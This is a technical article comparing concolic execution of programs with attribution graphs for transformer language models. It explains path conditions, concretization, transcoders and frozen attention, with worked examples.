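# Concolic Execution and Attribution Graphs: What an Explanation of One Run Says about Other Inputs

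## Programs, transformers and explanations of a single run

Concolic execution analyses software by running a program on one concrete input while recording, in symbols, how each value depends on that input. The name joins "concrete" and "symbolic". *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a practical way to generate tests, because the symbolic record of one run shows a tester which runs to try next. An attribution graph is a newer tool, made for language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to trace which internal parts of a model contributed to which others, and to the next word, for one prompt.

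Both methods explain a single run. Even if such an explanation correctly accounts for every step from input to output, how much it reveals about other inputs depends on the system. If a program only adds its two inputs, explaining one run is enough to show how it handles all of them, but a program with a separate rule for every input would need a new explanation each time. Most software lies somewhere in between, and language models presumably do too.

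Software engineers have faced this choice for decades in program slicing, the search for the statements that affect a given value. Early slicing tools looked for every statement that could affect the value on any input, as *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recounts. Korel and Laski then proposed looking only for the statements that did affect it in one execution. The resulting slice is shorter, but it alone doesn't show which statements will affect the value in another execution.

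### Branches, paths and constraint solvers

A branch is a point in a program where a condition decides which instruction comes next. An execution path is the sequence of instructions that one run goes through, and the outcomes of the branches determine it. A teaching example from Feng, in *Symbolic and Concolic Testing*, has three branches. The program takes two integers, x and y, and does the following:

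1. If x is greater than 0, set y to 2x; otherwise set y to x.
2. If y is at least 0, add 1 to it.
3. If x times y is greater than 0, return x; otherwise return y.

When the program runs with x = 1, all three conditions hold. The value of y becomes 2, then 3, the product is 3, and the program returns 1. If a symbol X replaces the number in the same run, y becomes 2X, then 2X + 1, and the program returns X. The first condition, X > 0, guarantees the other two, so this account of one run is exact for every positive x. The starting value of y does not affect the result, because the first step overwrites it.

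The explanation fails at x = 0. The first condition is false, y becomes 0 and then 1, the product is 0, and the program returns 1, but the rule "return x" predicts 0. At x = −5, the program returns −5, as the rule predicts, but it takes a different path. Here y is set to −5, the second step leaves it unchanged, and the product of the two negative numbers is positive. A correct prediction about a new input therefore does not prove that the explanation carried over. This will matter for language models, whose outputs are much easier to check than their mechanisms.

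Three two-way branches allow up to eight paths, but some may be impossible. A constraint solver, which is software that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions all at once, can check each path. It may return an example, prove that none exists, or give up. For instance, the path on which the first condition holds and the second fails requires X > 0 and 2X < 0. No number satisfies both, so no input follows that path. *Constraint Solving with Deep Learning for Symbolic Execution* (2020) explains that symbolic tools usually call a solver as conditions accumulate along a path and discard the path once the conditions contradict each other. In Feng's program, only three of the eight paths are possible, one each for positive, zero and negative x.

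Listing all the paths works here because the program is tiny. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches, and an unbounded loop can produce infinitely many. An analyst of a large program usually has a few runs and needs to know which other inputs would follow the same path as each one. Those are the inputs that satisfy every condition along the path, a list testers call the path condition.

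### The parts of a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network on which most language models rest. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the computation in a common notation. Each token first selects a row from a learned table. That row, a list of numbers, is the token's embedding. From then on the model keeps one such vector x for every position in the text, and each layer updates it by addition:

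x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block carries information between positions, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector, so the vector at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. It may be hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary item, called a logit, and another function turns the logits into probabilities.

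How much of this is easy to explain depends largely on which steps are linear. A step is linear if its output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input alone, so that doubling the input doubles the output. An affine step may also add a constant. In a linear step, each input contributes a fixed multiple of itself whatever the other inputs are, so an analyst can divide the result among the inputs unambiguously. Multiplication by a learned matrix and addition to the residual stream are both linear.

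The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a fixed curve to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both matrix steps are linear, but the curve is not. The curve's outputs are the neurons' activations. The simplest common curve is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Normalization is another exception. Modern transformers rescale the vector before each block to keep training stable. The standard version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip subtracting the mean and divide by the root mean square. The division breaks linearity because doubling every entry also doubles the denominator, which leaves the result unchanged. Attribution graphs depend on treating the denominator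 as a constant, which, as Ferrando and colleagues note, makes the whole operation affine.

### Attention: where to read and what to copy

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's computation separates into two operations, one that determines which positions the head reads from and one that determines what it copies from them.

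The first is the query-key step. For the current position i and each position j up to and including it, the head computes a score:

score(i, j) = x_i · W_QK · x_j / √d

Here W_QK is a learned matrix and d is the head's width. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector when the other is fixed, but it multiplies the two together. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this property. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives positive weights that sum to one, which form the head's attention pattern. Raising the score at one position therefore lowers the weights at all the others.

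The second operation is the output-value step. The head multiplies each position's vector by another learned matrix, W_OV, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) · x_j · W_OV

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the separate roles of the query-key and output-value steps with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The query-key step matches the second "Aunt" with the first and directs the head to the word that followed, "Sally". The output-value step reads the information stored there and writes it to the current position, where it can raise the score of "Sally" as the next word.

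For a given attention pattern, the output-value step is linear. The head as a whole is not, because the weights also depend on the input. A toy head makes this concrete. Let one position hold the number x and another hold 0, let each position's score equal the number it holds, and let the head copy those numbers unchanged. Softmax gives the first position a weight of e^x / (e^x + 1), so the output is that weight times x:

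x = 1: 0.73 × 1 = 0.73; x = 2: 0.88 × 2 = 1.76; x = 2 with the weight from x = 1: 0.73 × 2 = 1.46

Doubling the input more than doubles the output. An explanation that keeps the weight from the first run predicts 1.46, about 17 percent too low. No condition flipped between the two runs, and this head has no equivalent of the point where Feng's program switches to another path. The error also exists at x = 1.01, but it is much smaller.

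### Features and gates

Neurons are awkward units for an explanation because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train auxiliary models that describe the activations in terms of features. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations that is usually inactive and often matches something a person can name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan or the start of an acronym. In the models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, out of as many as 30 million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that features, unlike neurons and attention heads, are hypotheses about the variables the model uses rather than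 parts of its architecture. Such a hypothesis can be wrong even when the arithmetic based on it is correct.

A feature of this kind is active only when its input, a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, exceeds a threshold. When active, it contributes in proportion to its input; otherwise it contributes nothing. This on/off state is the feature's gate. A ReLU neuron also has a gate, with a threshold of zero.

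### Who has drawn the comparison

A gate looks much like a branch, and researchers have explicitly compared the two in ReLU networks since 2018. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) translated these networks into programs for their tool DeepCheck. Each unit becomes an if-statement that tests whether its input is positive, and a path through the network becomes a path through the program.

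The result is the same as in Feng's example. Once every gate is fixed, the network computes an affine function of its input, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) states in its definitions. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) gives a small example with two inputs and two hidden units, which receive x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. On the input (1, 0), the first unit is on and the second is off. The same is true wherever x₁ exceeds x₂, so the formula from that single run is exact on half the plane. Some combinations of gates cannot occur, just as some paths through a program are impossible. Six gates allow 64 combinations, but a network with six hidden units in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) divides its input space into only 22 regions.

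Concolic execution fits transformers less neatly than it fits programs, and less has been written about it. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs concolic execution on small transformers that classify images. The solver cannot handle the exponentials in softmax, so the paper replaces their arguments with the values from the concrete run, which in effect makes the attention weights constants in the symbolic formula. The paper uses this method to find inputs that flip a classification, not to explain one.

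Neel Nanda's notes from a conversation with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that the distinction between studying code without running it and studying it as it runs also applies to models. Somani's *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closer to the comparison with concolic execution by proposing to break a model into "local programs", each consisting of a region of inputs defined by linear inequalities and the affine function that applies there. A local program is nearly a path with its conditions, but the essay mentions neither concolic execution nor attribution graphs. It also calls standard attention the main barrier to this kind of verification in transformers.

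No one seems to have published this comparison for attribution graphs themselves, so it has to be worked out from the definitions of the two methods. Concolic execution fixes the branch outcomes of one run, which gives a formula for the output. Building an attribution graph fixes the attention patterns and normalization denominators of one prompt, which gives a network in which only the features' gates remain nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues instead compare the model behind their graphs to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with a simpler function that matches it near one point. The two analogies imply different failures. A path's formula is exact throughout its region and goes wrong only outside it, while a Taylor approximation generally becomes inaccurate as soon as the input changes. An attribution graph contains both gates, which suggest the first kind of failure, and frozen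 attention, which shows the second kind in the toy attention head.

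## How concolic execution follows one path through a program

An ordinary test run follows a single path, so it usually gives an incomplete picture of the property under study (Baldoni et al., 2018). Concolic execution gets more information from the same run by also keeping a symbolic store, which holds each variable's value as a formula in the original inputs, and a condition for every branch that depends on those inputs. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) and *CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha, 2005) each work out this method for C programs and describe a testing tool of the same name.

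### One round of the algorithm

Take a small program with two integer inputs, x and y:

1. If x is greater than 0, set z to 2x + y; otherwise set z to −x.
2. If z is greater than 10, print a warning.
3. Return z.

Starting from x = 3 and y = 1, one round goes like this:

1. The tool enters the symbols X and Y in the symbolic store as the values of x and y.
2. The first test, 3 > 0, comes out true. The tool records the condition X > 0.
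3. The program sets z to 7. In the symbolic store, z becomes 2X + Y.
4. The second test, 7 > 10, comes out false, so the tool records the opposite condition, 2X + Y ≤ 10. The program returns 7 without a warning. The path condition is now complete: X > 0 and 2X + Y ≤ 10.
5. The tool chooses one recorded condition, negates it, and keeps the conditions that came before it. If it chooses the last one, the result is X > 0 and 2X + Y > 10.
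6. A constraint solver looks for numbers that fit. One solution is x = 3 and y = 5, which gives z = 11 and triggers the warning.

The tool runs the program on the new input and starts over. It discards any conditions after the negated one, because the new run may never reach those branches. For example, negating the first condition leaves only X ≤ 0, which x = 0 satisfies. That run leads in turn to a request for X ≤ 0 and −X > 10, which x = −11 satisfies. Four runs cover the whole program:

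| Input | Path condition | Returned value | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 1 | X > 0 and 2X + Y ≤ 10 | 2X + Y | no |
| x = 3, y = 5 | X > 0 and 2X + Y > 10 | 2X + Y | yes |
| x = 0, y = 1 | −10 ≤ X ≤ 0 | −X | no |
| x = −11, y = 1 | X < −10 | −X | yes |

### What the path condition guarantees

*Higher-Order Test Generation* (Godefroid, 2011) defines a path condition as sound if every input that satisfies it follows the path, and complete if every input that follows the path satisfies it. The conditions in the table are both sound and complete. Nobody has run the program on x = 4 and y = −20, but this input satisfies the condition in the first row, X > 0 and 2X + Y ≤ 10, so the program will return 2 × 4 − 20 = −12 and print no warning.

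The guarantee follows from taking the branches one at a time. Every run executes the same instructions up to the first branch that depends on the input, so the formulas in the symbolic store are correct at that point for any input. If an input satisfies the first condition, its run takes the same branch as the original run and executes the same instructions up to the second branch, so the formulas are still correct there. The same reasoning applies at each later branch, so the formula for the returned value is correct for any input that satisfies every condition.

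If every path condition is sound and complete, and the solver never fails, repeatedly negating constraints runs every possible path exactly once. Godefroid adapts this theorem from the DART paper. The theorem also assumes that the program always terminates and does the same thing on the same input.

The symbolic arithmetic also has to match the machine's. Suppose the program stores 32-bit integers but the solver treats them as unbounded. For the second row of the table, the solver could return x = 1,073,741,824 and y = 0. Mathematically, 2x + y is far above 10, but on a machine where oversized integers wrap around, the result is a large negative number and the program prints no warning.

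### Replacing what the solver cannot handle

DART's solver could handle only linear conditions, and no solver can analyze a library function whose code is unavailable. When a tool reaches an expression its solver can't handle, it replaces the expression with its value from the concrete run and continues, a step called concretization.

The two 2005 tools, DART and CUTE, handle a product of two inputs differently. Suppose a program returns x times y, and the concrete run has x = 3 and y = 4. DART replaces the whole product with 12, while CUTE replaces only x and keeps 3Y. If y changes to 5, CUTE's formula correctly gives 15, but DART's still gives 12. If x also changes to 4, the correct answer is 20 and both formulas are wrong.

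This program has no branches, so every input follows the same path. A tool can predict that path correctly and still get the output wrong, because the guarantee about outputs holds only if the formula contains no frozen values that another input would change. CUTE's fixed factor resembles a frozen attention weight in an attribution graph, as a later section discusses.

Concretization can also corrupt the path condition itself. Godefroid's main example has two nested tests:

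1. If x equals hash(y), go on to the second test; otherwise stop.
2. If y equals 10, report an error.

Here hash is a function that scrambles its input in a way the solver cannot analyse. The program runs with x = 567 and y = 42, and hash(42) happens to be 567. The first test succeeds and the second fails. With hash(y) replaced by 567, the tool records:

X = 567 and Y ≠ 10

This condition is true of the run but not sound, because 567 was the hash of 42 and the condition lets y take almost any other value. When the tool negates the last part, the solver returns x = 567 and y = 10, an input that should reach the error. But if hash(10) is 66, the first test fails and the program stops before the second. The run has left the path that the symbolic analysis predicted, which testers call a divergence.

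Godefroid's remedy is to pin every input that appears in the replaced expression to its value from the run:

Y = 42 and X = 567 and Y ≠ 10

This version is sound. Negating the last part now requires y to be both 42 and 10, so the solver finds no solution and produces no misleading test. But sound concretization avoids the false generalization here by not generalizing at all, since the condition covers only the input the program has already run. Many more inputs follow the same path, because for every y other than 10 there is an x that equals its hash.

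Feng's teaching slides call it sound to replace symbolic values with concrete ones, because a concrete value is one instance of the symbolic one. The hash example shows that this holds only if the tool also pins the inputs. Concretization can also lose completeness, as an example from the slides shows. A program computes z as the remainder of y² divided by 50 and reports an error if z equals x and is below 10. After a run with y = 7, the tool replaces z with 49. It then gives the solver the condition 49 < 10, which can't be satisfied, and treats the error as unreachable, although x = 1 and y = 1 would trigger it.

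The harm an unsound condition does depends on the branch. Godefroid changes one symbol in the hash program, so that the first test passes when x differs from hash(y). A run with x = 33 and y = 42 passes it, and the unsound condition is X ≠ 567 and Y ≠ 10. The tool negates the last part and tries y = 10, perhaps keeping x at 33. This reaches the error unless hash(10) happens to be 33. The recorded value 567 is still the wrong hash for y = 10, but nearly every x differs from nearly every hash, so the mistake rarely matters. A sound condition would fix y at 42, and the tool would miss the error.

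Sound concretization is also hard to implement, because a tool has to detect every place where its symbolic record is imprecise, including all the effects of library and operating-system calls. An unsound tool can model the instructions it supports and ignore the rest.

### How often predictions fail

Both 2005 tools check their predictions. DART stores the branch outcomes it expects from the next run and restarts from a random input if the actual outcomes differ. In one of its examples, the first branch tests whether x³ is positive. The solver cannot express this condition, so DART records nothing for it. If the first run has a negative x, DART next tries a positive x with y = 20 to reach an error on the side of the branch that runs only when x is negative or zero. The run takes the other side instead, and DART raises no false alarm because it reports only errors that actually occur.

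Sen and colleagues write that executions in their experiments almost always followed the prediction, but they give no rate. By contrast, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008) measured divergence in several runs of Microsoft's tool SAGE and often found rates above 60 percent, as they report in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*.

Differences between the tested programs probably explain much of the gap. CUTE tested its own data structures and a C library of about 2,000 lines. SAGE worked on compiled Windows applications, including media parsers that could execute hundreds of millions of instructions on one file. It concretized all multiplication, division and bitwise arithmetic, did not emulate some processor instructions, and did not track memory addresses that depended on the input. Some of the programs also behaved slightly differently from run to run.

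Small errors add up over long paths. The starting file for one of the media parsers produced 3,202 branch conditions. If each recorded condition had an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing on a new input, a path with 1,000 of them would diverge about 63 percent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows that a record can be accurate at almost every branch and still mispredict most paths.

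SAGE found more than 30 new bugs despite its divergence rate. Testers can tolerate wrong predictions because they run every input the solver returns, so they see each divergence and lose only one test to it. Someone who uses the recorded formula to explain inputs without running them doesn't find out which predictions are wrong.

### Keeping the unknown part symbolic

There is an alternative to freezing the hash at 567. In the method that Godefroid calls higher-order test generation, the tool gives the unknown function a name, h, and leaves it in the condition:

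X = h(Y) and Y ≠ 10

This condition describes the path exactly and requires no knowledge of what h does. Godefroid proves that such conditions are always sound if the tool recognizes every unknown function and each one is deterministic, with known inputs and outputs.

Finding a new input is then harder, because a solver that may choose h freely could assume that h(0) = 0 and return x = 0 and y = 0, which is useless if the real h(0) is not 0. The tool therefore looks for a strategy that works for every possible h. To reach the error, the strategy is to set y to 10 and x to h(10). If the tool has not yet recorded the value of h(10), it first runs the program with y = 10, records that h(10) is 66, and then runs the program with x = 66 and y = 10.

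Godefroid considers this too demanding to apply to everything in a large application, and suggests using it for specific functions that a person has identified. For example, it can be used on programs that read a programming language and recognize keywords such as "while" by their hashes. The tool records the hash of each keyword as the program starts, and can later look up which word produces the hash it needs. In a preliminary experiment on a simple parser, a partial version of the method got through the keyword stage, where ordinary concolic testing did no better than random inputs.

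### From one path to many

The most direct way to learn about other paths is to keep negating branch conditions. The SAGE paper illustrates this with a function that compares a four-character input with "bad!" and reports an error if at least three characters match. The first run uses "good", which has no matches, and records that the first character is not b, the second is not a, and so on. Negating each of these four conditions separately gives four new inputs with one match each. Repeating the process gives six inputs with two matches, four with three, and one with all four, for a total of 16 paths including the first.

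Most possible inputs follow the same path as "good". If each letter can be any of 256 byte values, a random input avoids all four matches with probability (255/256)⁴, or about 98.4 percent. The other 15 paths share the remaining 1.6 percent and include every error, so an explanation of one run can hold for nearly all inputs without covering any that cause an error.

SAGE negates all the conditions from one run before analysing another run, because the symbolic analysis is slow. On one media file, an analysis took 25 minutes on average, while testing a file took seconds. A search that generated only one new input per analysis produced 18 tests in over ten hours, while SAGE's search produced 1,253 in about the same time. SAGE also found a serious flaw in how Windows read animated cursor files. Triggering the flaw required a file with two headers of a certain kind, and extensive random testing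 had missed it because all the starting files had only one. SAGE started from a file with one such header too, but it recorded 341 conditions and built a file that caused a crash after 7,706 tests.

No tool can cover every path through a large program by negating branch conditions, because the number of paths grows exponentially. Testers call this path explosion. Godefroid states in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (2007) that running all possible paths does not scale to large, realistic programs. The problem is worse for programs that respond to events. On a web page with three buttons, at each step a user can click any button or stop, so the number of click sequences has no limit.

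One response is to choose paths carefully. In *Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics*, Cha, Hong and colleagues (2019) compared rules for deciding which branch to negate next and found that none was best for every program. A rule that avoids branches already seen in the same context reached the most branches in one program but did worse than random choice in another. Their own tool learns a rule for each program. Better rules make the sample of paths more useful, but the sample still doesn't cover every path.

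**Summarizing functions.** A tool can instead describe a function once and reuse the description wherever the program calls it. The summary lists the function's path conditions, each with its result. For the first step of the program with x and y, it would be:

(X > 0 and Z = 2X + Y) or (X ≤ 0 and Z = −X)

If a program calls this function ten times on unrelated inputs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through the calls, but the summary still has two cases. The solver must choose a case for each call, but the tool does not have to run every combination. Christakis and Godefroid (2016) used summaries with SAGE to work towards proving that the Windows cursor parser was free of certain classes of errors. They chose by hand which functions to summarize.

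**Merging paths.** Two paths that split at a branch often meet again soon afterwards. In *State Merging for Concolic Testing of Event-driven Applications*, Vandercammen and De Roover (2025) give an example in which three independent tests each set a variable to 0 or 1, and a fourth test checks whether the three variables add up to 3. Without merging, there are eight paths. If the tool merges the two sides after each test, the first variable becomes a single formula, "1 if the test succeeded, otherwise 0", and only two paths remain, one for each outcome of the final test.

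The merged account covers more inputs because its formula includes the branches, which also makes the formula more complicated and harder to solve. Merging is especially difficult in concolic testing because each path comes from a separate run and the tool has to join them afterwards. On eight small web applications, Vandercammen and De Roover's tool covered more of the code in fewer runs with merging than without it.

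**Dropping irrelevant conditions.** Before calling the solver, CUTE keeps only the conditions that share an input with the negated one, directly or through a chain of other conditions. On average, about an eighth of the conditions remained. The omitted conditions still hold because the new input keeps the old values wherever the solver did not change them. Dropping them therefore saves time without enlarging the set of inputs that follow the path.

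An explanation can cover more inputs if it leaves out conditions that don't affect what it is meant to explain. In the program with x and y, the path of the first run requires 2X + Y ≤ 10, but that test affects only the warning. An explanation of how the program computes z can omit the test, and the formula 2X + Y then holds for every positive x.

The conditions for a single path through a loop can be much too narrow to describe what the loop does in general. The SAGE paper describes a loop that reads a byte and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0. For a byte with value k, the tool collects a condition for every round and removes those that others imply. The two remaining conditions are that the byte is greater than k − 1 and at most k. Only k satisfies both, so each starting value has its own path, even though the loop does essentially the same thing every time.

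An analyst could run the loop with 3, 7 and 200, notice that it takes 3, 7 and 200 rounds, and propose that the number of rounds always equals the starting value. A property that holds at a given point in every run is an invariant, and a correct one would replace hundreds of path conditions. But observations alone do not establish an invariant. The proposed rule fails for a starting value of 0, because this loop subtracts before it tests, so the value wraps around to 255 and the loop takes 256 rounds.

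*Lightweight Concolic Testing via Path-Condition Synthesis for Deep Learning Libraries* (2025) introduces PathFinder, a tool that tests the code of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries developers use to build neural networks. A later section covers concolic testing of trained networks. Maintaining a formula for every variable would be too slow in code this complex, so PathFinder uses examples to infer what each branch condition probably is. It does this through inductive program synthesis, which searches for a short expression that agrees with the examples.

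The resulting path conditions are approximate, so an input that satisfies one may still take a different path. For finding bugs, the gain in speed outweighed the loss of accuracy. PathFinder reached 57 percent more branches on average than existing tools that test the same libraries by generating inputs without analysing the code. It also found 61 crashes, 59 of which developers confirmed as previously unknown.

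## How an attribution graph is built for one prompt

A concolic tool can follow a program step by step because the program's steps are already readable. A language model's steps are not, so researchers building an attribution graph first replace parts of the model with parts that are easier to interpret. They then run one prompt, hold the remaining difficult operations constant, and calculate how much each part contributed to later ones. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in a joint review by researchers from several labs that have reproduced the method, describe the resulting graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes a particular sum, such as 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

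In one of their main examples, Ameisen and colleagues give an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continues it with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model presumably works out the acronym rather than recalling it. "DAG" is a single token, so one graph covers the whole answer.

### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

The MLPs are the hardest part to read. A feature before an MLP may affect a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear curve. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by training a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output in two steps:

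z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. A transcoder has the same general form as an MLP but many more units, and training keeps most of them at zero on any one input.

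Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

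Features that write to several layers are useful because models often amplify the same information repeatedly across layers. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each step of this amplification, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole series with one. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read but may skip steps that the original model takes, a risk that a later section examines with toy models.

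Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the predicted MLP outputs are from the real ones, y_ℓ:

L_reconstruction = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

The sparsity loss penalizes active features:

L_sparsity = λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

In this formula, a_i is the activation of feature i, and ‖d_i‖ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all its decoder vectors. Without that length, the transcoder could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoder vectors to compensate. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so for strongly active features the penalty works roughly like a count. The researchers choose λ and c, and a higher λ gives fewer active features but larger reconstruction errors.

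The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features. An average of 88 are active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5 percent. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, averages 235 active features per token and has an error of 21.7 percent.

### From a replacement model to a local one

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions and call the result the replacement model. Its attention and normalization work as usual, so it can run on any prompt. But each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it, and the errors accumulate.

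With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent confidence, so the rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Even so, a graph of this replacement model would often explain an output that the original model did not give.

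The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values, and make three changes to the replacement model:

1. **Attention patterns.** Each head uses the attention weights from the original run instead of computing its own.
2. **Normalization denominators.** Each normalization step divides by the number it used in the original run.
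3. **Error terms.** At every layer and position, the model adds the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.

On this prompt, every activation and logit in the local replacement model now matches the original exactly. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is. If the transcoder always predicted zero, the error terms would contain the entire MLP output. With a better transcoder, the features account for more of the computation and the error terms for less.

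A small error also does not prove that the features produce the output in the same way as the original MLPs. Researchers test this mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing both models and comparing their responses (described in a later section). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the two models behave identically only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

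Sometimes the error terms hide most of what an analyst wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features related to refusal.

### Where the freezing came from

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which a model runs twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The models in that paper had no MLPs, and the analysis left out normalization.

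Transcoders made it possible to extend the idea to models with MLPs. Dunefsky and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed and approximated each normalization step as multiplication by a constant. They acknowledged that fixing the attention weights hides how features influence which positions a head reads from, but they thought that knowing what the head copies was valuable enough on its own. They also suggested adding nodes to the graph for the transcoders' errors.

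Ge, Zhu and colleagues built a similar graph for the small language model GPT-2 in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). Errors in their graph are nodes without inputs or interpretations, and they remove these nodes before isolating a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues keep the errors in the graph, so a reader can see where the explanation is incomplete.

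### Calculating the edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- token embeddings
- active features, each at a particular position
- error nodes, which hold the error terms
- output nodes, which represent likely next tokens

An edge gives the direct effect of one node on a later one. For a source feature s and a target feature t, its weight is:

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ→t · e_t

The source's activation is a_s, its decoder vector for layer ℓ is d_s,ℓ, and the target's encoder vector is e_t. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. J_ℓ→t is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each entry of a later vector per unit of change in each entry of an earlier one. The researchers calculate it by treating the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs as constants, which programmers call applying a stop-gradient.

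This Jacobian is a sum over routes from the source's position to the target's. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's recorded attention weight and its W_OV matrix. The frozen denominators scale the vector by constants. No route passes through an MLP, because the features replace the MLPs. If s activates another feature that activates t, the graph shows this as two edges.

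The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, for the following reasons:

1. The input to t is the product of its encoder vector with the normalized residual stream at its position.
2. The residual stream is a sum of an embedding, decoder vectors multiplied by activations, error terms, learned constants and the outputs of attention heads.
3. With its attention pattern fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, and these consist of the same ingredients.
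4. Multiplying a sum by e_t gives the same result as multiplying each ingredient separately and adding the products. Each product is one edge.

So the input to t, written h_t, is:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t) + constant

The constant collects the learned biases. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the target in the acronym prompt is a feature at the last token that promotes an A as the second letter of the answer. An attention head gives the position of "Analytics" a weight of 0.5, and the product of the source's decoder vector, W_OV and the target's encoder vector is 0.9. All denominators are 1 and the constant is 0.

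| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Analytics" feature | 4 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1.8 |
| "In an acronym" feature at the last token | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Embedding of the last token | – | – | −0.4 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.2 |
| Input to the target | | | 2.2 |

One backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, finds all the edges into a node. For a feature node, the pass starts from the feature's encoder vector and works back through the frozen model. For an output node, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains, it starts from the vector that produces the token's logit, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes effects that raise all logits equally and therefore don't change the probabilities. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

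### Thresholds that still operate

The local replacement model does not freeze its features. Suppose the target in the table has a threshold of 0.5, and someone lowers the activation of the "Analytics" feature while the other sources stay the same. At half its original activation, the target's input and activation both fall to 1.3, as the edges predict. At zero, the input falls to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the target's activation is 0 rather than 0.4.

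*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes freezing attention and normalization as removing all nonlinearities from the local replacement model. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, state more precisely that the model is affine only as long as the same features stay active. Ge and colleagues note that each edge in their own graphs describes a linear effect, but that an effect passing through several nodes need not be linear, because any node along the way may switch off.

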